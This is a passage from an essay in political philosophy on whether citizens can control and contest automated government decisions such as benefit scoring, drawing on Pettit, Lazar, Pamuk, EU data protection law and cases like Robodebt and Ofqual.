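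The bias towards scandals hides domination more than it hides harm, because scandals begin with victims who know they have lost something. If a system gives accurate results but its director can secretly change the rules at any time, nobody has an incorrect debt to show a journalist. Claimants may even be pleased with the system. An auditor looking for such systems would have to examine some that had caused no complaints, and ask who could change their rules and who could stop that person.

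## What would it take for citizens to control a ruling algorithm?

A director who needs a minister's consent to change a program's rules does not have unchecked power over the people the program scores. But those people control the program only if they control the minister. Pettit has developed tests for whether citizens control a state, and these can be applied to software fairly easily.

### Influence and direction

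A passenger who grabs the steering wheel at random influences where the car goes but does not control it. Pettit's 2012 book *On the People's Terms*, as Sparks and Jayaram summarise it, similarly divides control into influence and direction.

Citizens have equal influence if they have roughly equal votes in competitive elections. Since a majority could still override everyone else, each person or group must also be able to contest public decisions. In his 2026 paper, Pettit includes challenges in the courts, the media and the streets. He regards challengers as acting in the people's name if others accept that the constitution entitles them to do so. On this view, a claimant who appeals against a program's refusal is helping the people check the benefits office as well as pursuing her own interests.

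Elections do not give public power a direction that everyone can accept, because each representative has a mandate from a different constituency and bargains with the others. The resulting law may not match the priorities of the electorate as a whole. The 2012 book therefore requires participants to rely only on reasons that all citizens can accept, so that the many people who may still dislike the result can accept the grounds for it. Citizens need not deliberate about every decision, because election campaigns and court hearings show over time which reasons are acceptable, and officials can then apply them.

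Parliament does not have to debate every variable in a model, but somebody has to be able to give an acceptable reason for each one. If a model counts late replies to official letters against a claimant, she may think this harsh but can see why an office might care. If it counts the language she speaks at home against her because speakers of that language made more errors in the past, she has no reason to accept this as a ground for suspicion, even if the correlation is real. A statistical model finds both patterns in the same way. Sparks and Jayaram point out that designers can confine a program to acceptable factors more reliably than a ministry can confine an official. That is an advantage only if citizens influence which factors count as acceptable.

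### What uniform code restrains

Pettit describes three powers that would let a state dominate its citizens. *Corralling* power is the power to force people to live in the state's territory or to stop them leaving. *Discriminatory* power is the power to treat any individual as the state likes, without treating like cases alike. *Discretionary* power is the power to impose whatever laws the state likes on everyone.

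Uniform code does not limit corralling power. A border program that checked every traveller against a list would enforce a ban on leaving more thoroughly than guards who might take bribes or feel pity. Pettit's remedy is a constitutional right to leave. He does not treat the fact that everyone must live under some state as a sign of any state's power, because it is a historical necessity in a world divided into states. An agency that closes its counters and makes everyone deal with a program cannot claim the same necessity, since it could have kept the counters open.

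Code is most effective at limiting discriminatory power. Pettit would restrain this power through the rule of law, which requires general and fairly stable laws that people can understand and follow, and that different agencies interpret uniformly. He adds that these constraints probably need independent courts to work. A program that applies one formula to every file makes interpretation uniform with almost no effort.

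But the formula also determines which cases count as alike. The legal theorist Paul Gowder, on whom Sparks and Jayaram draw, holds that neither laws nor officials' interpretations of them may make irrelevant distinctions between people, meaning ones that public reasons do not justify. A program can make such distinctions with perfect consistency. In August 2020, after school-leaving exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the English exams regulator Ofqual used a program to award grades. The program relied partly on how earlier pupils at the same school had done, so two equally able pupils could get different grades because they went to different schools. By the program's measure, these were different cases. Student protesters thought the measure favoured the privileged.

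Officials can also choose where to run a program, even if it applies the same rules to every case. An office that checks every claim from one district for fraud and none from another discriminates between the districts.

A government keeps its discretionary power when a program applies its rules. It can write a harsher rule, and the program will apply it to everyone. Pettit relies on elections and contestation to limit this power, since a government can apply a rule uniformly and still ignore what citizens think.

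### When a refusal is bad luck

A people might control its state collectively while some of its members remained exposed to domination. To rule this out, Pettit asks how people could regard a decision that went against them, such as one to build a prison in their backyard. If they share equally in an adequate system of control, they have good reason to think that the choice of site was just tough luck and need not have come from officials' hostility or indifference.

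The test depends on what would have happened without the ill will. Officials may have disliked the neighbours, but the decision still passes if a properly working system would have put the prison there anyway. The neighbours do not have to be convinced, since they may be mistaken about the officials' motives, and they can keep campaigning against the prison. Robodebt fails the test because a properly working system would not have demanded money from people who owed nothing.

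A scoring model is harder to judge. Suppose a model refuses claims partly because claimants have often moved house, and a woman who has moved four times loses her benefit. She can ask whether the formula is the same for everyone and whether the office recorded her moves correctly. Even if both answers are yes, she does not know why moving house counts. The manager who chose that variable may have wanted to get rid of the tenants on one estate, who move often. Suppose the office had to test every variable and publish the results, and frequent moves did predict invalid claims. A manager with no dislike of the tenants would have included the variable too, so the refusal was tough luck. But if the manager was free to pick among several variables that worked equally well, the manager's dislike of the tenants may have determined which one was used.

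The woman would therefore need to know something about the models that the office did not use. Two models might each refuse 2,000 of the same 20,000 claims and make the same number of mistakes, but agree on only 1,600 of the refusals. Each would then refuse 400 people whom the other would accept, and since the models are equally accurate, accuracy is no reason to prefer either. The people refused were unlucky if the office chose by lot or by a rule it had published beforehand, but they have grounds for suspicion if it first looked at who would lose under each model.

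It would also help her to know how her neighbours fared. Suppose people on her estate make 500 of the 20,000 claims but receive 150 of the 2,000 refusals, when their proportionate share would be 50. She could not learn this from her own letter. The disparity would be a reason to investigate, though it would not prove hostility, because people on the estate may differ from other claimants in relevant ways.

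Very few claimants would make all these inquiries, but the test does not require them to. It concerns what people have good reason to think, and an independent tribunal or auditor that had made the inquiries could give them that reason. However, such a body might not understand a complex model well enough to do so.

### Could the people become the master?

Pettit relies on the people to check the state. By his account, the philosopher Thomas Simpson and, following him, Kolodny object that a people able to control the state would be an unchecked body with power over every individual. Kolodny adds that this body would not have to act against anyone itself, because it could stop checking the state and let the state interfere.

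Pettit answers with his distinction between agents that make plans and teams that only follow them. An electorate has procedures for choosing representatives, challenging the government and, in some countries, changing the constitution, but none for forming a judgment about one citizen and acting on it. He compares the people to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. He makes the same reply to Kolodny's further point. Drivers can follow the rules together without being able to agree to abandon them, and a people can likewise check a state without having a shared plan to stop.

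This reply succeeds only if people's plans are harmless. The lifesavers in Pettit's example only follow plans, yet they could dominate swimmers if their task gave them enough latitude. Citizens of ancient Athens had a ready plan to use against individuals. They could vote once a year to exile a man for ten years without accusing him of a crime. Pettit thinks no plausible procedure for controlling a state would give the people such a plan, and few modern constitutions contain one.

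Giving citizens direct control of a program's settings may accidentally give majorities a new power over minorities, unless the law limits what a vote can change. Suppose a city lets residents vote online on how much weight its fraud model gives to each variable, and the new weights take effect overnight. A majority that disliked one district could vote to treat living there as a sign of fraud. Voters would then have a shared procedure for interfering with a particular group, and that group would be more dominated than if the city had never let residents vote on the weights.

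### Kolodny's weaker standard

Kolodny requires less of democracy. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks influence is equal if anyone subject to a power has as much opportunity as anyone else for "informed, autonomous influence" over how it is used. Nobody can then complain of being subordinate to another person because that person had a greater say.

For formal voting, Kolodny measures influence by the chance of casting the deciding vote, assuming that every pattern of other people's votes is equally likely. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl decide by majority whether to make a benefits model stricter. Bob and Carl can vote yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Ann's vote is decisive in the two patterns where they disagree, so her chance is one half. The same is true of Bob and Carl, so all three have equal influence. But suppose that only Ann claims benefits, and that she always votes for leniency while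 Bob and Carl always vote for severity. Ann's vote then never decides the outcome, but Kolodny's measure still puts her influence at one half because it counts all four patterns as equally likely, however Bob and Carl actually vote.

Kolodny calls the assumption "utterly artificial and unrealistic", and he admits that his standard could permit persistent minorities and even gerrymandering. He also leaves open whether equal influence is necessary, because other conditions might keep officials from ranking above citizens, such as officials using their power only for impersonal reasons, being subject to their own decisions, and having to answer to citizens. Pettit thinks these conditions would help against domination if a constitution forced officials to meet them. But he suspects Kolodny sees them as ideals for officials to live up to, which would leave citizens dependent on the officials'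 good character.

Kolodny's standard is weak, but it would still rule out some common arrangements. If an engineer at a software company chooses a refusal threshold alone, she has an influence over claimants' lives that none of them has. She cannot defend it by pointing to everyone's vote for parliament unless parliament had some real part in her choice. Pettit would require more than a vote on the threshold. Ann would also need a way to contest the rule, and Bob and Carl would need to offer reasons that she could accept.

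### Five decisions to control

An automated program in government depends on at least five decisions: whether to automate, what goal to pursue, which data and threshold to use, what to do in each case, and whether to withdraw the program. Citizens may control some and have no say in others.

Public debate is perhaps most neglected when a government decides whether to automate. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) discusses Albania's announcement that an AI avatar would choose the suppliers for all government contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. The government aimed to end corruption. The article reports Eric Schmidt and Andrew Sorota's worry that citizens may welcome rule by algorithm too quickly when democratic institutions falter. People who have dealt with corrupt officials may have good reason to prefer a program, but if those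 are their only two options, their preference is weak evidence that they control either.

A vote in parliament is better but not conclusive evidence of citizens' control. In April 2019 the Danish parliament approved a law to automate decisions about job seekers, even though a pilot had found that the algorithm made no difference to officials' decisions. Citizens had influence through their representatives, but it is hard to see what reason for the law an unconvinced job seeker could have accepted.

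Erman (2025), in *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy*, proposes that the demands of democracy should vary with the kind of decision. For routine, low-stakes decisions, such as those on standard applications, rule-based software may be enough if it is transparent and accountable. Decisions that involve value judgments or large social effects may need public deliberation, and officials cannot hand them over entirely to machine learning without losing legitimacy. Citizens would then not have to debate every routine decision. But somebody has to decide which decisions are routine, and officials who wanted to avoid a debate would be tempted to classify a value judgment as routine.

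Citizens can control a program's goal without understanding its statistics. Suppose a model estimates the probability *p* that a claimant is not entitled to a benefit. Paying her is a mistake with probability *p*, and refusing her is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. Parliament decides that refusing an entitled person is nine times as bad as paying someone who is not entitled. The office should then refuse a claim only if *p* is greater than 9 × (1 − *p*), which means above 0.9. If parliament thought both mistakes equally bad, the office should refuse whenever *p* was above 0.5. The threshold follows from a judgment that any voter can have a view on. An office that refuses the 10 per cent of claims with the highest *p* implicitly makes the same kind of judgment.

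The calculation is reliable only if the model's probabilities are accurate. About nine in ten of the claims that score 0.9 must be invalid, and whether they are depends on the training data. Erman expects a few multinational companies to build most public-sector systems for a world market, while agencies use them in particular places under particular laws. Retraining a system on local records may not solve the problem, because those records are often incomplete or systematically flawed. A claimant could then lose her benefit because of patterns among people in another country, under rules that her fellow citizens never made. Voters cannot inspect the data themselves, so their control over this stage depends on experts who answer to their representatives and not to the company.

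Control of a single decision should belong mainly to the person it concerns, who would exercise it by appealing. If the public could vote on individual claims, it would have the kind of plan that Simpson and Kolodny fear.

Withdrawing a program is a separate decision from adopting it, because a government may keep a program going long after the reasons for adopting it have failed, as Australia did. The British government abandoned Ofqual's program-generated grades within days, but the pupils had advantages that most benefit claimants lack. They received their results at the same time, could compare them with their teachers' assessments, and had parents in every constituency. Claimants receive letters one by one, and each may think that the mistake is hers. A legal power to withdraw a program may also be worth little. If the office has dismissed its caseworkers and nobody remembers how to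 assess a claim by hand, parliament cannot switch the program off without interrupting benefits.

### Panels, councils and parliaments

Annette Zimmermann and colleagues want the public to help decide "whether and how AI will be deployed and to what ends". Elections give citizens little chance to do this, since each vote covers schools, taxes and defence as well as software. Panels of randomly chosen citizens and councils of affected people can involve the public more directly.

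Three citizens' juries in Britain show that people without technical training can reach clear, usable positions on automated decisions within a few days. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, commissioned the first from the Royal Society of Arts, and 25 to 29 people from England and Wales met over four days in 2018. Two more juries, with 36 members in all, met in Coventry and Manchester in February 2019 for the data protection regulator and a health research centre. The jurors considered automated decisions in health care, the labour market and criminal justice. All three juries wanted explanations. The Coventry and Manchester juries thought automated decisions should be explained wherever a human decision-maker would have to give an explanation, and the earlier jury supported a legal duty to explain and a right of appeal.

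However, the organisers of the juries had chosen the questions. In Coventry and Manchester they asked jurors about the trade-off between a system's transparency and its performance, which assumed that the system would be used. Jurors discussed software that matches organ donors with recipients, but not what would make the matching just. They could influence how agencies explain decisions, but they had little chance to consider the goal or reject automation, and their conclusions were not binding.

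The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a further objection to panels. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), she argues that people govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, endorse the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. Citizens have to defer to others on many things, but they should not have to do so blindly, with no chance to reflect and object. She thinks proposals to leave decisions to a majority, to experts or to a randomly chosen few require such blind deference. The 36 jurors may have thought hard about automated decisions, but the millions of other citizens have not, and they did not choose the jurors.

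A later extension of her argument adds algorithms to the list of shortcuts. Governments ask citizens to defer to a program because it is supposedly neutral and more accurate than officials, which makes the usual public reasons seem unnecessary. On this view, having experts write rules for the program and a panel approve them only adds two more shortcuts. European data protection law is similarly limited, because it lets individuals contest some fully automated decisions but does not make an agency justify to the public why it automated them. The remedy is a wide and continuing public argument about which decisions to automate and why.

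Lafont sets a high standard, and no public could argue seriously about every program its government runs. The political theorist Robert Goodin has replied that deference is a matter of degree. A panel can make deference less blind if it publishes its reasons and starts an argument in parliament and the press. Deference becomes more blind if officials cite the panel's verdict to end an argument.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more participation is worth having. He argues that it takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions. A government could still justify more participation if AI coerced people, had pervasive effects on them or drew them into new schemes of cooperation, but he thinks that AI by itself does none of these things. It is coercive only in areas that were already coercive, such as public administration, and its pervasive effects come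 from the society around it. He favours democratic governance of AI through deliberation, but rejects the assumption that more participation is always better. A chapter that Aarón Moreno Inglés co-wrote in *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025) discusses his argument.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, and that this is a form of coercion even if no single system forces anyone to do anything. They also argue that one cannot separate a system's effects from society's, because designers build values into the system, for example when they define what counts as fair.

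On ruling algorithms, the two sides are closer than they seem. Himmelreich accepts that public administration is coercive, so his criterion allows for democratic control there. His argument implies that this control should apply to the agency's power, whatever tool it uses. A printed checklist used to refuse benefits would need as much control as a statistical model with the same effect. That seems right, and Pettit would have no reason to disagree. The concern about the burden on citizens also remains. A separate panel for every program would exhaust the public's patience, and people with free time and confidence would probably have the most say.

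Other critics worry that agencies and companies use participation to win consent. Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing", and Abeba Birhane and colleagues compare it to the way colonial rulers co-opted local authorities. The planner Sherry Arnstein described a similar problem in 1969, using a ladder of participation. On the lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. On the middle rungs, they consult people but need not act on what they hear. Citizens share or hold the power to decide only on the top rungs. Amsterdam's Participation Council was on the middle rungs, because it could advise against Smart Check but not stop it.

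An agency that invites people to take part usually decides whom to invite, so it can leave out the most persistent objectors next time. Maas and Moreno Inglés suggest that an independent person with a legal role in the design process should advise on whom to include. Developers would publish what participants told them and how they used it, and participants could challenge the developers. These measures would make it harder to ignore people, though Maas and Moreno Inglés also note that participants can seldom refuse a system altogether.

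Giving affected people a veto would put them at the top of Arnstein's ladder, but it would conflict with equal influence. A council of benefit claimants that could block any fraud check would have more power over public money than other citizens have. Claimants could answer that other citizens are not subject to the model's decisions. That is true, but other citizens do pay when it approves invalid claims. Elected representatives can weigh both interests, demand documents from an agency and bind it by law. However, they can neglect a small or unpopular group at little political risk, as the three-person vote on Ann's benefits illustrates.

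A claimants' council could be given the power to suspend a program until the elected assembly had voted on it in public. Claimants would probably lose many of those votes, but the politicians who voted against them would have to say why, and claimants could challenge those reasons in court or at the next election.

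## Can citizens contest a decision whose reasons they cannot see?

Challenging a decision usually means disputing the reasons for it, so a right of appeal may be of little use to someone who does not know them. Suppose a benefits office refuses every claim that its model scores above 0.9 and tells a claimant only that she scored 0.93. She has a right to appeal, which Pettit counts among the ways citizens check the state, but she does not know what to argue.

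### Secret, complex or missing reasons

Sometimes a person or company has the information and withholds it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the example of COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants. Its owner keeps its workings secret as intellectual property. Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove, because a court or parliament can order the owner to disclose the information.

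Disclosure may not help if the system is too complex to follow. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a rule that anyone could look up. Lazar adds that the outputs of such models often jump or change direction unexpectedly. The claimant's score might rise when her monthly earnings go from 300 to 400 euros and fall again at 500, even though the benefit rules don't change at either point. The office can measure how often the model was right about past claims and still be unable to trace why it gave her a score of 0.93.

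A model can also be public and simple and still not provide the kind of reason the law requires. Suppose the office publishes a formula that adds points for every house move, and anyone can do the sum on paper. The claimant has moved four times, so she resembles people whose claims turned out to be invalid. But her legal entitlement depends on whether she herself meets the conditions for the benefit, and the resemblance does not establish that. Similarly, a police officer who fines a driver for speeding has to show that the car exceeded the limit. Showing that it was a sports car would not be enough, even if drivers of sports cars speed more often. The office has already disclosed everything about the formula, so more disclosure cannot solve this problem.

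People accept some decisions without reasons. An officer who compares a driver's face with her licence photograph cannot say much about how he recognised her, and nobody expects him to. When software takes over a step like this, such as reading a number plate, citizens lose no explanation that they used to have. But a claimant does lose one when a model replaces a caseworker who had to state her grounds for thinking that he did not live alone.

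### Why the reasons should be public

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a just society must treat people as equals and let them see that it does. People disagree about justice, make mistakes about it and tend to favour their own interests without noticing, so they cannot rely on officials' assurances alone. Christiano's theory is mainly about legislatures, but it extends to the agencies that carry out their decisions. Under the extended theory, an agency's decision is legitimate only if it serves the legislature's aims and rests on reasons that connect the law with the facts of the case. Those reasons must also be accessible to the person concerned and to others with a stake in the decision. A judge who convicted a guilty man by tossing a coin would violate this principle of publicity even though the verdict was correct. A refusal based on a statistical score seems to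 violate it too.

A more permissive version of the argument allows an agency to use an opaque model if the agency has given public reasons for adopting it and the people who hear appeals do not rely on such a model themselves. The second condition helps a claimant more. Good public reasons for adopting a model do not explain why the agency refused her claim, but a tribunal can ignore the score, decide the claim afresh from the statute and her papers, and give its own reasons. She can then contest the agency's decision without seeing the reasons for it, provided the tribunal makes the agency prove its case and does not expect her to find the flaw in the model.

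Lazar derives a similar requirement from the idea that citizens authorise some people to govern them. He compares authorisation to consent, which is doubtful if someone does not know what she has agreed to. In his example, a town picks 100 litter constables at random, tells only them and keeps no record. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish cannot prove her authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any. He therefore thinks that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials are using their power legitimately and with proper authority.

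According to Lazar, officials owe this explanation mainly to the political community, and not only to the person whose claim they refused. They have to be able to show which rules the system applied, what data it learned from, whether it treated like cases alike, and who authorised each person who shaped it, but they do not have to explain the inner workings of a neural network. They should also be able to show whether a trivial change in someone's file would have reversed the result. If publishing all this would help people cheat, officials can explain themselves to citizens' representatives in a secure setting.

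The most doubtful step in Lazar's argument is his claim that people are not treated as equals if they cannot tell whether they are. A government might respect every limit on its power even if few people there could tell that it did, and some philosophers would call that government legitimate. Republicans need not settle this dispute, because they care about whether somebody with the power to stop the office can see enough to do so.

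*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) challenges the starting point of such arguments. It argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. The first claim is plausible, but the second matters little for a benefits office, because the officials who adopted the model have these obligations even if the model does not.

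### Sparrow's four republican worries

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master. He has since turned to governments' present use of AI. In *Slaves to the algorithms?*, an online talk for Monash University on 4 May, Sparrow (2026) gave republicans four reasons to worry about algocracy. Only the abstract, which outlines the arguments, appears to be public.

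His first reason is that citizens will often be unable to contest decisions made with AI because they cannot understand the reasons for them, which casts doubt on the decisions' legitimacy. The second concerns liberty, since decisions are arbitrary in the republican sense if citizens cannot contest the outcomes or the justification for using AI at all. Third, relying too much on AI is likely to weaken the civic virtues that people need to defend their liberty. Fourth, AI is so powerful that it may free governments from any fear of revolution.

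The first two reasons depend on the assumption that people cannot contest what they cannot understand, which is too strong when a tribunal can decide the claim afresh. If the question is how much a claimant earned in March, the tribunal can look at her payslips. The assumption is more plausible when a decision is based on a prediction that nobody can check, as in Lazar's example of a defendant whom a judge detains before trial because a program predicts that he will reoffend. There is no fact about what he would have done if released, so a higher court can only replace one prediction with another. The defendant then badly needs to know what the program's prediction was based on.

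Sparrow's other two reasons do not depend on opacity. Even a fully transparent program could cause people to lose the habit of scrutinising officials if it served them well for years. A government that needs few employees also has less to fear from their refusal to cooperate, whether or not it publishes the code. Sparrow recommends making AI decisions publicly contestable, looking for ways to protect the political culture of democracies, and not developing applications that would give governments too much power. Explanations help mainly with making decisions contestable.

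### Officials' reasons are hidden too

Defenders of automation can reply that human officials are no more transparent than automated systems. Officials may not know why they decided as they did, and may write down reasons they thought of afterwards. Defenders can therefore argue that if hidden reasons make a decision illegitimate, human government was never legitimate either.

Suppose a caseworker refuses a claim because she dislikes the claimant's accent, but writes that the claimant lives with a partner who earns too much. The claimant will probably never discover the real motive, but she can show that her partner moved out in January, and the refusal should then be overturned whatever the motive was. An insincere reason is still useful to her because the decision legally depends on it. It also makes it harder for the caseworker to approve the next claimant with a well-paid partner. Lazar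 answers the reply in a similar way, arguing that officials can explain what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who authorised them without analysing their private motives.

An explanation of a score often lacks this legal role, so refuting it may not change the decision. Suppose the office tells the claimant that her score was high mainly because she had moved house four times, and she proves that she moved only once. The office corrects the number and runs the model again, but her score falls only from 0.93 to 0.91, and the office still refuses her.

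The explanation may also be inaccurate. Complex models are hard to interpret, so engineers often build a simpler model that imitates the original and explain that one instead. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, warn that after-the-fact explanations of a model's decisions simplify the model and may mislead the public about its normative features. A language model can mislead more persuasively, because it can write a fluent letter justifying a refusal even if the letter does not reflect how the office decided.

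In one respect, though, software is easier to test than a caseworker. An investigator can change one variable in 20,000 files, rerun the model and count how many results change, but a caseworker cannot forget a file and judge it afresh. Lazar recommends such tests but notes that they can miss discrimination, because a model may still infer a person's race from other information after the race variable is changed.

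The comparison with officials therefore shows that opacity about motives is not unique to machines. But when a score replaces a stated reason, claimants still lose a ground that they can disprove. A legislature could restore it by requiring the office to give a statutory ground for every refusal and to withdraw the refusal if that ground is false.

### What an explanation lets people do

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk judges explanations by what they enable people to do. Pamuk starts with counterfactual explanations, which identify a change that would have produced a different result. An immigration office might tell an applicant that she would have received a residence permit if she had had more money in the bank. Such an explanation is easy to understand, and the office can produce it without examining the model's inner workings. It also helps the applicant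 plan what to do before she applies again.

Pamuk thinks this help also lets whoever selects the suggested changes steer what people do, because many different changes could reverse a decision and the usual methods find only a few. She imagines a child protection program that tells parents how to get their child back. It might advise them to be punctual for appointments, but also to move house or have mental health treatment. Parents could hardly ignore the advice, even if they could not see what it had to do with their child's safety. It would give them more power to get what they want, but it would also give the state power over how they live. An official can give intrusive advice too, but parents can argue with her.

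Pamuk applies the same criticism to "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for designated terrorist groups, and the press reported 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half. The students saw no evidence against them. Pamuk argues that if the government had told each student which phrases had led it to revoke the visa, other students would have learned to avoid those phrases, and the public would still not have known whether the policy was justified.

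That seems right about the effect on other students, but it underrates the value of counterfactuals in court. If a student could prove that she would have kept her visa had she not criticised a government, she would have strong evidence that officials had punished her for her opinions. Counterfactuals are more useful for challenging a decision than for complying with it, because they can show that the office relied on a ground it had no right to use.

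Detailed disclosure of a model has a different weakness. Hardly anyone can interpret a model's variables and weights without an expert, and governments often hire that expert from the company that built the system. Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps call screeners in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county published much of its data and methodology and paid for outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk complains that county officials never defended their choices in a forum that reached the families most affected.

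Pamuk also wants governments to offer "system-level justifications" that explain why they chose the system's goal, how they weighed one kind of mistake against another, and which groups gained or lost. When Ofqual's program awarded exam grades, nearly 40 per cent of pupils received lower grades than they expected. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. Pamuk thinks this explanation was effective because it let the public connect those aims with the losses of good students at large state schools. The head of Ofqual and the education department's most senior civil servant both lost their posts.

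According to Pamuk, the program would have passed Lazar's tests, since ministers had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by race, sex or any other legally protected category. But Lazar's test of treating like cases alike forbids distinctions based on any morally irrelevant feature, which arguably includes a pupil's school. Pamuk argues more convincingly that citizens have to settle politically which features are relevant.

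A justification of the whole system also does not give citizens enough information to contest how it treated them individually. A pupil who fully understood Ofqual's aims could protest against the rule, but to show that the program had misapplied it to her, she needed to see her own ranking and her school's past results.

### What European law offers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known source of rights against automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Where a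 law authorises the decision, as it usually would for a benefits office, Article 22 requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect her. A government with a parliamentary majority can therefore decide, within limits that courts may enforce, what protections its citizens have against these decisions.

The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap, because many agencies have an official approve each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score, and the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Similar reasoning could apply to a company that scores claimants for a public office, if officials rely on the score as heavily as the bank did.

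In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind. The court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

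The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, with the strengths and weaknesses Pamuk describes. The customer could use it to discover that the credit agency had the wrong address for him, but it would not tell him whether the agency had any good reason to take addresses into account.

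In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that could change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that they would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft by the member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position is not yet law, and the European Parliament still had to adopt its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The existing Article 22 applies until the Parliament and the member states agree.

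The EU's AI Act adds a right that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can ask the body that used the system for a clear explanation of its role and of "the main elements of the decision". These systems include ones that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. However, the Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so Robodebt's division by 26 would probably have fallen outside the Act.

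It is also uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU adopted an amendment on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, which covers uses such as benefit decisions, and 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert, a legislation tracker, lists a new date for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

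Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so a claimant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. An office could answer that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying them do not apply until the new date. Courts may have to settle this. Meanwhile, a claimant who does not know that a model scored her is unlikely to ask for an explanation of its role.

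Spain's Supreme Court went further against secrecy in September 2025, when it ordered the government to give the source code of a program called BOSCO to Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government. BOSCO checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills, much like the one in Portugal. Civio had asked for the code in 2018 because it suspected that the program was rejecting people who qualified. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed.

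This remedy suits BOSCO because the program applies coded rules. A programmer can compare the code with the regulation line by line, and if they differ, every household affected by the difference has a ground of appeal. The source code of a statistical model would reveal less, since it may show how the model was trained but not what it learned. Few households could read the code themselves, so the ruling helps claimants only through organisations such as Civio.

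### Who has to prove the mistake?

Even a good explanation helps only people who act on it. Suppose an office pays a benefit to 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 (2 per cent) are committing fraud. A model flags 1,200 of the fraudsters (60 per cent) and wrongly flags 4,900 of the 98,000 innocent recipients (5 per cent). About 80 per cent of the 6,100 flags are therefore wrong, although the model clears 95 per cent of innocent people.

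If the office stops payment on every flag and one in ten of the 4,900 innocent people flagged appeals, 490 people appeal. Even if all of them win, the other 4,410 lose their benefit and the error is not corrected. A clearer letter might double the number of appeals to 980, but 3,920 innocent people would still go without their benefit.

The office might not notice how often the model is wrong. If it judged the model by successful appeals, it would count 490 mistakes among 6,100 flags and put the error rate at 8 per cent, a tenth of the true figure. To find the true rate, it would have to investigate a random sample of flags, including those that nobody had challenged. Recipients could not work out the rate from their individual explanations, because each knows only about her own case.

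One appeal in ten is a realistic assumption. In the United States, private insurers run a large part of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and patients often need an insurer's approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in 2025 that these insurers had refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. About 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. Many may have been correct, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but the reversals show that the absence of an appeal is poor evidence that a refusal was correct.

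Appeals against decisions made by people also often succeed. KFF's figures cover decisions by staff as well as by programs, and British tribunals have in recent years decided roughly two thirds of appeals against officials' decisions on the main disability benefit in the claimant's favour. Automation reduces the work an office must do to issue a refusal, but an appeal still takes the claimant as much time and causes as much worry as before.

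The office could instead keep paying until an official had examined the flag and found evidence of fraud. Suppose the benefit is 500 euros a month, and an examination or an appeal takes three months. If payments continue, the 1,200 flagged fraudsters receive 1.8 million euros in that time, some of which the office may recover. If payments stop, the 4,900 innocent people go without 7.35 million euros, and most of them remain without their benefit afterwards. Continuing to pay also requires officials to examine all 6,100 files, which takes 12,200 hours at two hours each. Stopping payments avoids this work by leaving claimants to find the mistakes.

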